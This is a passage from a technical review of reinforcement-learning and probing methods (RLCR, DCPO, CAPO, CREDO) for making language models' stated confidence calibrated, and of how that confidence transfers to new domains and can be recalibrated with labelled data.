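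1. To raise *A*, the update shifts probability from wrong responses to right ones.
2. The model is overconfident, so *C* is greater than *A*, and better calibration requires a lower *C*.
3. To lower *C*, the update shifts probability from responses with high confidence to responses with low confidence.
4. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Lowering *C* therefore takes probability away from right responses, which undoes step 1.

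They compare the two directions by how each would change the response probabilities. The result is a negative number times the covariance between correctness and confidence, so the directions conflict whenever that covariance is positive.

Suppose half the responses are right and state a confidence of 0.9, while the other half are wrong and state 0.7. Then *A* is 0.5, *C* is 0.8 and the gap is 0.3. If the update moves 0.1 of the total probability from right responses to wrong ones, *C* falls to 0.78, as step 3 requires, but *A* falls to 0.4, so the gap grows to 0.38. Moving the same amount towards right responses raises *C* to 0.82 and *A* to 0.6, which narrows the gap to 0.22.

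In this example, then, raising accuracy improves calibration. The proof misses this because it treats *A* as a fixed target when it calculates the calibration update, although *A* changes with the same probabilities. If calibration error is the squared gap (*C* − *A*)², including the change in *A* turns the result into

2(*C* − *A*) × *A*(1 − *A*) × (1 − *d*),

where *d* is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. This is positive for any overconfident model that gets the question right some of the time, so the conflict disappears.

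RLCR also scores the confidence of each response separately, rather than the average. At 90% confidence, the Brier penalty is 0.80 larger for a wrong answer than for a right one, so the calibration term adds to the incentive to be right. At 20% confidence, the penalty is 0.60 larger for a right answer, which cancels most of the bonus for correctness. Calibration and correctness conflict only when stated confidence is below 50%, which for a reasonably calibrated model happens on hard questions.

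Ma and colleagues' own results fit this narrower conflict. On MATH-500, where accuracy is about 90%, RLCR scored only 0.2 points lower than the RLVR model that did not have to state a confidence. On the 2024 olympiad-qualifying exam (AIME24), RLCR scored 32.8% and the same RLVR model scored 42.5%. That exam has only 30 problems, which the models attempted four times each, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

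They also report that the size of RLCR's updates fluctuated during training. The updates fluctuated as well in a version of their own method that kept the goals of accuracy and calibration separate but still compared confidence with single outcomes. The fluctuation therefore seems to come from judging a probability by one right-or-wrong result, and it isn't evidence that the two goals conflict.

### A format fault that looked like forgetting

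The largest out-of-domain accuracy loss in Damani and colleagues' experiments was in the mathematics model with the supervised warm-up. It averaged 43.8% on the five non-mathematical datasets, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for RLVR, although it was as accurate as the others on mathematics. The team first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew.

The model's responses show that it lost accuracy mainly because it wrote unrelated numbers as final answers, as described earlier. The loss was largest on the two multiple-choice sets, where accuracy was 12.5 points (CommonsenseQA) and 10.7 points (GPQA) below plain RLCR's. On SimpleQA, where the model seldom knows the answer anyway, it lost less than a point.

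Average accuracy rose to 49.8% when one line was added to the prompt to warn against this, recovering six of the seven points lost relative to plain RLCR. The remaining one-point loss may be due to real forgetting or to chance.

Damani and colleagues blame long training on mathematics for the fault. That can't be the whole cause, because the RLVR and plain RLCR models trained on the same problems and did not develop it. The warm-up must have contributed, perhaps by establishing a tendency that reinforcement learning then strengthened. Developers should read a sample of the wrong answers before changing the reward to fix a loss of accuracy.

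### Training only the confidence

The simplest way to protect accuracy is to apply the calibration reward only to the text after the answer, as Damani and colleagues did when they trained their RLVR model further with the Brier score.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.50 |
| Confidence text only, after RLVR | 62.0% | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.57 |
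| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.68 |

Accuracy still fell by about a point on both kinds of question, at least as much as under RLCR. The same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so training the confidence can change the answer even if the reward is applied only to the confidence. The method also requires a second training run and leaves the model's confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

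However, separate training may not have caused the weaker AUROC. Unlike RLCR, this method started from a model that RLVR had already made certain of almost every answer.

### Separate rewards in one training run

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, trains the answer and the confidence together but rewards them separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a number for its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in RLVR. The number's reward is the negative of its distance from a target, which is the average of the group's success rate and the response's own correctness. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each part, and a mask applies each advantage only to that part's tokens. A lucky guess with a confidence far from the target therefore gets full credit for the answer and a penalty for the number.

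| Method (Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, asked only for an answer | 60.4% | – |
| RLVR, asked for a confidence too | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| DCPO with the two parts trained together | 57.3% | 0.26 |
| DCPO without the group's success rate in the target | 58.7% | 0.14 |
| DCPO without the response's own correctness in the target | 60.5% | 0.21 |

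DCPO matches RLVR's best accuracy while also training the model to state a confidence. On Qwen3-8B, it beats RLCR by 4.3 points, averaged over the same five test sets. This comparison is fair because both methods started from the same model, used the same problems and trained the model to state a confidence. DCPO also leads on this average by 3.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7 on Qwen3-14B. However, about three fifths of the Qwen3-8B gap comes from two olympiad-qualifying exams with only 30 problems each, and the two methods tie on MATH-500.

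Training both parts together, with nothing else changed, lost 3.5 points of accuracy, which is the best evidence that separating them helps. But separation does not protect the answers completely. Accuracy fell by two points when the group's success rate was removed from the target, even though that change affects only the reward for the confidence number.

DCPO's weakness is that it penalizes the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and a target, instead of the squared distance. Suppose the model solves a question 60% of the time. The target is then 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell whether its response is right, it should state 0.6, which is 0.24 from the target on average. Stating 0.8 reduces the average distance to 0.20, so DCPO rewards overconfidence here. With the squared distance, 0.6 would be best. Ma and colleagues' proof that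 the method gives calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but this penalty isn't one. DCPO's measured ECE is still slightly better than RLCR's, so the flaw did little visible harm on these problems.

### Rewarding the ranking of answers

CAPO, a method from April 2026, changes how GRPO weighs responses and doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measure confidence by perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the words it wrote. The training is meant to give right responses lower perplexity than wrong responses to the same question.

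They show that GRPO, without its division by the standard deviation, pushes every pair of right and wrong responses apart with the same force, however far apart they already are. This can widen the average gap while making the ranking worse. For example, if two pairs each have a gap of 0.1, both are in the right order. If the gaps change to 1.0 and −0.1, the average rises to 0.45, but the second pair is in the wrong order.

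CAPO replaces the constant force with one proportional to 1/(1 + exp(*t*/*τ*)), which shrinks as the gap *t* grows. With *τ* = 0.5, the value used for the 7-billion-parameter model, a pair in the wrong order by 1 gets a weight of 0.88, a tied pair gets 0.50, and a pair in the right order by 1 gets 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on wrong answers to which the model assigned high probability and right answers to which it assigned low probability.

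CAPO also discards some responses as misleading. It drops right answers that are very improbable under the original model, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that are very probable under that model, since their reasoning may be nearly correct. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or fell. Adding the filter to ordinary GRPO did not improve the ranking, so the new weights are necessary too.

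Across six mathematics benchmarks, models trained with CAPO were about as accurate as those trained with GRPO, or more accurate. On a 2025 olympiad-qualifying exam, the chance that the larger model gave a right response higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. When Wang and colleagues used confidence to choose among several responses on two such exams, the larger model's accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO.

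These results don't show that CAPO is better than RLCR, because Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and did not compare the two methods. Their measure also compares responses to the same question, whereas the AUROC in most of the other studies compares answers to different questions. And because perplexity is not a probability of being right, a user could tell which of two answers is safer, but not whether either is 40% or 90% likely to be correct.

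### Reading confidence from two reserved words

Fan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to having models write their confidence as text. Training is then limited to the numbers a model happens to write, and sampling those numbers adds error. If a model should state 0.8 but writes 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average is right, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.8. This extra penalty disappears if the model always writes the same number, which is one reason to expect little variety in stated confidence. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the models trained with RLVR, RLCR and DCPO all used the equivalent of fewer than ten distinct values.

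The CREDO method (September 2026) reserves two special words in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model writes an answer and an analysis, the system reads the probabilities of both words. The model's confidence is the "high" word's share of their combined probability. For example, if "high" has a probability of 0.6 and "low" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. This value varies smoothly with the model's weights, so training can calculate exactly how to change them to reduce the squared error, rather than relying on the model to write a better number by chance.

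Like DCPO, CREDO rewards the answer separately from the confidence and sets the confidence target by mixing the response's correctness with the group's success rate. It scores confidence by its squared distance from the target, which removes the bias described above, but the mixing still pulls confidence towards the question's success rate. With equal weights, eight responses and a question the model solves 40% of the time, the best confidence for an answer that is certain to be right is about 0.74, not 1. Mixing makes the target less noisy but reduces the differences in confidence between answers to the same question.

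CREDO also uses confidence to improve accuracy. When training the answers, it gives more weight to responses whose outcome was further from the model's confidence. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer has a discrepancy of 0.9 and a correct one 0.1, so the wrong answer gets more weight.

Fan and colleagues compared CREDO with methods including RLCR and DCPO, averaging over several training runs, and report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration on both mathematics and code. The test was fairer than most because they applied the weighted-average reading described earlier to the other methods, so that CREDO would not win merely because its values are finer. However, CREDO's confidence exists only as a pair of word probabilities. A developer can display it next to the answer, but a user who has only the model's text cannot see it.

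### Classification decisions

A similar trade-off appears when a model picks from a fixed list of labels and its confidence is the probability of the label it writes. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. The tasks were common-sense questions and deciding whether a prompt is safe. They compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the correct label directly, without reasoning. Averaged over the three models and both tasks, the results were:

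| Training | In-domain accuracy | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0.21 | 83.0% | 0.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.4% | 0.06 | 85.0% | 0.07 |
| RLVR | 84.1% | 0.15 | 87.9% | 0.12 |

RLVR models are about three points more accurate than supervised ones, but the supervised models are far better calibrated, including on new datasets. Only the RLVR models reason before they decide, so these differences may not come from the training method alone. Supervised training minimizes the log score of the correct label, so we would expect it to produce good calibration.

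Reasoning seems to make the label's probability useless as a measure of confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in at least 94% of them the label had a probability above 0.99. The label only repeats a decision the model has already made in its reasoning, so reinforcement learning has almost no well-calibrated responses to favour. They therefore added a training term that adjusts the label's probability directly, much as CREDO does with its reserved words. This kept accuracy at RLVR's level and lowered ECE by up to nine percentage points.

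### Joint or separate training

Damani and colleagues suggest that training answers and confidence together helps confidence transfer, while Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals interfere with each other and should be trained with separate updates. Both could be right, because the first claim is mainly about confidence in new domains and the second is mainly about accuracy in the training domain.

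The evidence that separate training protects accuracy is stronger than the evidence that joint training improves transfer. DCPO's joint version differs from the full method only in training jointly, while Damani and colleagues' comparison also changed the starting model.

Two studies described earlier compared RLCR with DCPO from the same starting point, training Qwen3-8B on mathematics and testing it mostly on factual questions. The two methods had almost equal out-of-domain AUROCs in the CalibSFT experiments, but in Ni and colleagues' experiments RLCR's was 0.05 higher, and RLCR was also better calibrated. Joint training may therefore help somewhat, but by less than the gap between 0.68 and 0.57 in Damani and colleagues' test suggests. DCPO also differs from RLCR in its target and its penalty, and either could explain the difference.

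A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same base model with RLCR's Brier penalty and the same prompt. One copy would receive the combined reward on every word. The other would receive the correctness reward on its answer and the Brier penalty only on the text after it. Repeating each training run several times and testing accuracy and AUROC on both mathematics and factual questions would show whether separating the rewards protects accuracy and whether it weakens transfer.

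## What the model has learned when its confidence transfers

An RLCR model trained on HotpotQA gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones even on trivia and school mathematics, so it has learned something that applies outside HotpotQA. There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true.

A model whose confidence transfers may have learned to use an internal sign of uncertainty, such as how strongly it favours one answer over the alternatives. It may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right. It may have learned to find weak points in its answer by writing an analysis of it. Or training may simply have lowered its confidence everywhere, which improves calibration wherever the model was overconfident.

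| What the model may have learned | AUROC on a new dataset | Calibration on a new dataset | Confidence in a mistake it always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| To read an internal sign of uncertainty | well above 0.5 | good if the sign is as reliable there | high |
| Which topics it does well on | about 0.5 within an unfamiliar topic | good only by luck | the same as for other questions on the topic |
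| To look for flaws in its reasoning | above 0.5, but lower without the written analysis | good if the checks work there | low if the check finds the flaw |
| To state lower confidence everywhere | little change | better where the model was overconfident | lower, but no lower than for right answers |

### More than a general lowering

Much of the improvement in calibration comes from the model lowering its confidence overall. When Lee and Lee shuffled their mathematics-trained model's confidence values among its answers, about nine tenths of the improvement in ECE remained. The mechanism behind this lowering could be simple. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a compact circuit inside the model, and intervening on that circuit substantially improved calibration.

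Lowering every confidence value equally does not change their order, so it cannot explain a higher AUROC. But a model that writes 100% after nearly every answer may still give 90% a higher probability after some answers than after others, and calibration training could make such existing differences show up in the number it writes. Fan and colleagues found evidence of this. When they averaged over the numbers a model could have written, most or all of RLCR's advantage in AUROC over RLVR disappeared.

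Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, reach a similar conclusion from a model's internal activity. They trained a model with a reward of 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. On factual questions, its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. The trained model got 35.8% of the questions right. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.230, so the model's confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones.

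They then examined the activity at the point where the model writes its confidence. Before training, the model mostly gave high numbers for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, its confidence shifted towards low numbers for wrong answers and fell only somewhat for right ones. Most of the model's internal representations changed little. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had, although they tested this only on factual questions.

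### Accuracy near the training data, consistency farther away

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what kind of signal a model learns to use when predicting its own accuracy. They trained ten open models to do this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model gave its confidence before answering and wrote no reasoning.

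Each topic went entirely into either the training set or the test set. For example, models trained on biology, law, physics and eight other subjects were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. The training and test topics in arithmetic were more similar. The training set contained addition, subtraction and multiplication by longer numbers, and the test set contained multiplication by one-digit numbers.

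Yax and colleagues calculated two quantities from the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often.

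The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this rise may come from a change in how the models reported confidence, because the untrained models wrote a percentage and the trained ones produced a number through a probe.

The trained confidence did not follow accuracy equally well everywhere. The table gives its correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

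| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, different topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, different operations or sizes | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The other models showed the same pattern. On new topics in science and medicine, confidence correlated better with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, it correlated better with accuracy, by 0.27. But when the arithmetic-trained models answered science and medical questions, their confidence also correlated better with consistency.

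Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. They measured how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

The models learned to track their own consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned to track their accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, since the model reads its own state, and accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model answer.

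A probe at the end of the network might just copy the option probabilities, which the model computes there. To rule this out, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and confidence largely stopped tracking accuracy closely on arithmetic.

The arithmetic result may have another explanation. Training also adjusted the network through a small set of added weights, which could have given it some skill at arithmetic. A network that can work out the right option can detect when the original model's top choice is wrong. Its confidence would then reflect new skill at the task as well as information about past performance.

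Earlier work also found that consistency transfers well. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that probes trained to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning detected errors on unfamiliar tasks better than probes trained to predict accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that, in models such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model would commit to an answer than to whether the answer was right.

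### A mistake the model always repeats

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When asked to choose among Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, it gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The table compares this invented case with a question the model can answer and one it is unsure about.

| Question | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Consistency |
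|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.97 | 0.01 each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| An obscure capital | 0.40 | 0.20 each | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Capital of Australia | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Suppose a model almost always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If its confidence is based only on consistency, it has to be equally confident in both answers. If answers this consistent were right 90% of the time in training, that confidence would be about 90%. Asking about Australia ten times would not expose the mistake, because nearly all the answers would be "Sydney".

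Yax and colleagues saw this pattern on the medical questions. Confidence was accurate where the model usually chose the right option, but far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although accuracy on many questions did.

Consistency tracking would also explain why AUROC often transfers better than calibration. For example, a model might give consistent answers to half the questions in its training domain and scattered answers to the other half, with the consistent answers right 90% of the time and the scattered ones 30%. It would learn to state confidences of 0.9 and 0.3. In a new domain with the same split, its consistent answers might be right only 50% of the time and its scattered ones 10%. If it still stated 0.9 and 0.3, both confidences would be too high, but the higher one would still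 go to the answers more likely to be right.

| | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In a new domain, consistent answers are still more likely to be correct than scattered ones, so the model's confidence mostly ranks its answers in the right order, but the confidence levels it learned in training no longer match its accuracy. RLCR's results resemble this, since its ECE rose sharply on new datasets while its AUROC hardly changed. However, any other sign of error that becomes less reliable in new domains would have the same effect, so these results do not prove that RLCR relies on consistency.

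### From a probe to a calibration reward

Yax and colleagues' training differs from RLCR in ways that could change what a model learns. They gave each model its exact accuracy on every training question as the target, whereas RLCR scores the confidence a model writes against a single right-or-wrong outcome. Their models went through the questions up to eight times, rather than once as in RLCR, which made it easier to memorize performance on each one. After training, their models could no longer answer questions, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model learns to answer questions and estimate its confidence together.

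The lack of written reasoning may matter most, because a model that gives its confidence before answering has no solution to check. After long reasoning, though, the probabilities of the final words no longer reflect how often the model would have reached a different answer.

A test by Damani and colleagues suggests that RLCR's confidence depends on the particular solution. They sampled 16 complete responses to each question and, separately, 16 analyses of a single fixed solution. Confidence varied more across the complete responses than across the analyses. If the model judged only the topic, or only how much its answers to the question tend to vary, every response to the same question should get about the same confidence.

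Some of this variation may be noise. Yu and colleagues found that stated confidence varied widely among responses with the same meaning and did not correspond to how many responses agreed. Damani and colleagues found that, on new datasets, the RLCR model's average confidences in mutually exclusive answers to a question often added up to more than 1. They could not exceed 1 if the model were reporting how often it would give each answer.

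### RLCR's three proposed explanations

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than separately trained classifiers: the model reasons in writing about its uncertainty, its accuracy keeps changing during training, and the same network produces and judges the answer.

Written reasoning helps on new datasets, though less than the calibration reward does. Damani and colleagues found that the analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predict whether an answer was correct, but did not help a classifier with 7 billion.

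The RLCR model has 7 billion parameters, so a network of its size can apparently detect the same signs of error from the solution alone. The model might still need the analysis to turn those signs into a number. The test also used only held-out HotpotQA questions, and the analysis might help more in a domain where the signs of error are unfamiliar.

The analysis may also partly put into words a judgment the model has already formed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports experiments on Gemma 3 27B that disrupted the model's access to its answer, then restored its internal activity at chosen points. Restoring the activity immediately after the answer brought back part of the original confidence. This suggests that the model has some of the information behind its confidence before it writes the number, although Gemma had no calibration training and other mechanisms may also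 contribute.

The second proposal, from Damani and colleagues, is that what an RLCR model learns might be more robust because it has to keep adjusting its confidence during training. As the model gets better at answering, a confidence that was right earlier in training becomes too low. Ni and colleagues' results offer some support, since their companion network transferred better when it learned from responses produced throughout a training run than when it learned only from the finished model's responses. But the earlier responses also contained more mistakes, which may have helped regardless of the order.

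The third proposal is that a shared network lets the confidence draw on the representations the model used to solve the problem. Consistent with this, the log-loss classifier, a separate network of the same size, ranked answers less well than RLCR on new datasets. But the linear probe on the RLVR model's activity ranked them even less well, so access to the representations is not enough. That probe read the final layer, which may be a poor choice. Kale (July 2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that probes were usually best calibrated in the middle layers and often got worse towards the final layer.

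### Internal signals that do not cross domains

Kale's main experiment tested whether a model's internal activity before it answers can predict the confidence signal in its activity afterwards. Kale first trained a probe on the activity after the answer to predict whether the answer was right. Kale then trained a predictor on only the activity before the answer to match that probe's output. The experiment compared this predictor with an ordinary probe, which was trained on the same early activity but directly on whether the answers were right.

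Kale then applied the trained predictors to new tasks without retraining them. The method transferred to new datasets within the same domain. With 500 training examples, its average ECE over five models was 0.27, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary probe. It did not transfer well between factual recall, logic and mathematics, where it beat the ordinary probe at only three of seven training-set sizes. Kale concludes that these signals do not seem to form a universal representation of confidence.

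Both methods had an ECE of about 0.6 across domains. Always stating 50% would have given an ECE of at most 0.15, because Kale balanced the data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. The predictors must have given extreme probabilities that were often wrong. They may still have ranked some answers correctly, but Kale reports only ECE for this test, which doesn't measure ranking.

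A general signal could also exist even if a simple probe trained on one dataset can't detect it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. New probes trained on each of those datasets found a usable signal, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.96. Training on several datasets together improved transfer, by 23 to 42 points in three of the models. This fits Damani and colleagues' expectation that more varied training data would help.

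Transfer also depends on the model. When probes were applied to a new dataset in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), those on a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Those on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of it.

### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

If a model's confidence comes mainly from knowing which questions are hard, another model should be able to predict its success equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by having Qwen and Llama models predict their own and each other's success from the question alone. The two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and also Llama's.

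This could be misleading, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that three models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions. They therefore tested probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activity now did about 5% better than a probe on the other model's, but it had no advantage on mathematics.

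The small advantage on factual questions may come from the model's attempt to recall the fact, which another model cannot observe. If so, training on factual questions could teach a model to base its confidence on that attempt, which it can do in many subjects, while training on mathematics might mostly teach it which problems look hard. This would fit the somewhat weaker ranking of answers after mathematics training, but nobody has tested the link. The probes also use only the question, so they leave out anything a model learns from its own written solution.

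### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could train two versions of the same base model with RLCR on HotpotQA, one with the written analysis and one without, and have each version answer every question in a distant domain 50 times. They would then select the questions on which at least 45 answers agree, and pair questions the majority got right with questions it got wrong, matching them by topic and level of agreement.

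If confidence follows consistency, average confidence should be the same for the right and wrong answers in these pairs. If it is lower for the wrong answers, the model detects mistakes that consistency cannot reveal. If this gap appears only in the version with an analysis, that would suggest that writing the analysis helps the model detect them. To check, the researchers could replace the analysis of a wrong answer with a reassuring one and see whether the model's confidence rises.

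Shuffling confidence values would test the other two explanations. If shuffling them within each topic leaves AUROC unchanged, the model has learned only how difficult each topic is. If shuffling them across the whole dataset leaves both AUROC and ECE unchanged, it has learned only a suitable overall level of confidence. Running the same tests on the RLVR model, with confidence averaged over the numbers it could have written, would show which of these abilities existed before calibration training.

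## Using and correcting the confidence in a new domain

A user of a calibration-trained model has to decide which of its answers to act on. If the stated confidence is accurate, the user can choose a confidence threshold by weighing the benefit of acting on a right answer against the harm of acting on a wrong one. In a new domain, the confidence may be too high or too low, and the user needs some labelled answers from that domain to find out which.

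### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and withholding the answer earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the user should accept answers with *p* above 0.75.

The threshold changes if there is a better alternative than not answering. Suppose the model can pass the question to a person who always supplies the right answer, with *h* points deducted for doing so. Passing the question on then scores 1 − *h*, so the model's own answer is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 1 − *h*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 and *h* = 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.9.

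Now suppose the model's confidence is always 0.2 too high, and it answers 100 questions at each of five confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | True chance | Right | Wrong | Points for all 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 | −140 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 70 | 30 | −20 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | +20 |

A user who accepts every answer with a stated confidence above 0.75 gets 300 answers, 90 of them wrong, and loses 60 points, which is worse than accepting none. Raising the threshold to 0.95, where the true chance of being correct is 0.75, keeps only the answers in the last row and earns 20 points.

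Confidence that is too low also loses points. On CommonsenseQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model is about 61% confident but 91% accurate. Accepting every answer would earn about 0.65 points per question under this scoring, but a confidence threshold of 0.75 would probably reject many of them. The same model is overconfident on SimpleQA, so subtracting a fixed amount from its confidence in every domain would help on SimpleQA but hurt on CommonsenseQA.

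### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

To correct the confidence, the user grades the model's answers to a random sample of questions from the new domain, then fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the share of answers that are right. Platt scaling, the S-shaped curve mentioned earlier, takes the log-odds of the stated confidence *q*, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), multiplies them by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability.

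For example, subtracting ln 3 from the log-odds divides the odds by three. A confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), 0.75 becomes 0.5, and 0.5 becomes 0.25. A user who wants a true chance of at least 0.75 can apply this correction or raise the threshold on the stated confidence to 0.9. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the user first has to clip these values, for instance to 0.01 and 0.99.

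Two other common methods are temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by a single fitted constant, which moves every value towards or away from 50% but not across it. It therefore can't fix a domain where the model states 60% and is right 12% of the time. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which can follow a more irregular pattern but gives some neighbouring confidence values the same result.

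These curves correct the level of confidence, but a curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. The RLVR model's AUROC on SimpleQA is 0.50, so the best a curve can do there is give nearly every answer a confidence of about 12%, the model's accuracy.

Because correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, it matters only to users who rely on the confidence values themselves. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that, in tests on altered images, Platt scaling changed no decision in any of 88 comparisons when the rule accepted a fixed share of answers. With a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, it lowered the error rate among accepted answers from 7.9% to 5.4% on one dataset.

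### How many labels, and from where

Molas suggests fitting Platt scaling to a few hundred of the user's own labelled examples. Fewer can be enough to correct a large error. If the model gets 60% of the questions right, 50 labels measure its accuracy to within about 14 percentage points, and 400 labels to within about five. Fifty labels are therefore usually enough to detect confidence that is 0.2 too high, but not confidence that is 0.05 too high.

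*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, a different team from DCPO's, August 2026) tested how well such curves work on mathematics problems. It found that 50 labels were enough for substantial improvements, and that a hard dataset needed fewer labels than an easy one because models make more confident mistakes on hard problems. Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of problems right on GSM8K but only 35% on the harder GSMHard, so a random sample of 50 answers would contain about nine errors from GSM8K and about 32 from GSMHard.

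They also fitted curves on one dataset and applied them to the other. They measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the final answer, not as a number the model stated. The table gives the ECE, with isotonic regression first and temperature scaling second.

| Model and test set | Uncorrected | Curve from the other dataset | Curve from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 / 0.54 | 0.06 / 0.09 |
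| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.04 |

Curves fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard in all four cases, while curves fitted on GSMHard worsened it on GSM8K in three of four. The difference in accuracy between the two datasets probably explains this. Llama's confidence was close to 100% on both. The GSM8K curve lowers it to roughly 82%, which is still far too high for GSMHard but closer to Llama's accuracy there. The GSMHard curve lowers it to roughly 35%, which turns mild overconfidence on GSM8K into severe underconfidence.

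With isotonic regression, the remaining error was about the same in both directions (0.41 and 0.36 for Llama, 0.26 and 0.30 for Qwen). The directions differ mainly in how large the error was before the correction. A curve fitted on another domain can therefore help a badly overconfident model, but it leaves much more error than one fitted on the target domain.

A curve fitted to one model may not work for another either. A curve fitted on Qwen's GSM8K answers raised Llama's ECE on the same dataset from 0.17 to 0.62 with isotonic regression and to 0.82 with temperature scaling. Users should refit the curve after retraining or replacing a model. None of these models had calibration training, and nobody appears to have run the same test on RLCR's stated confidence.

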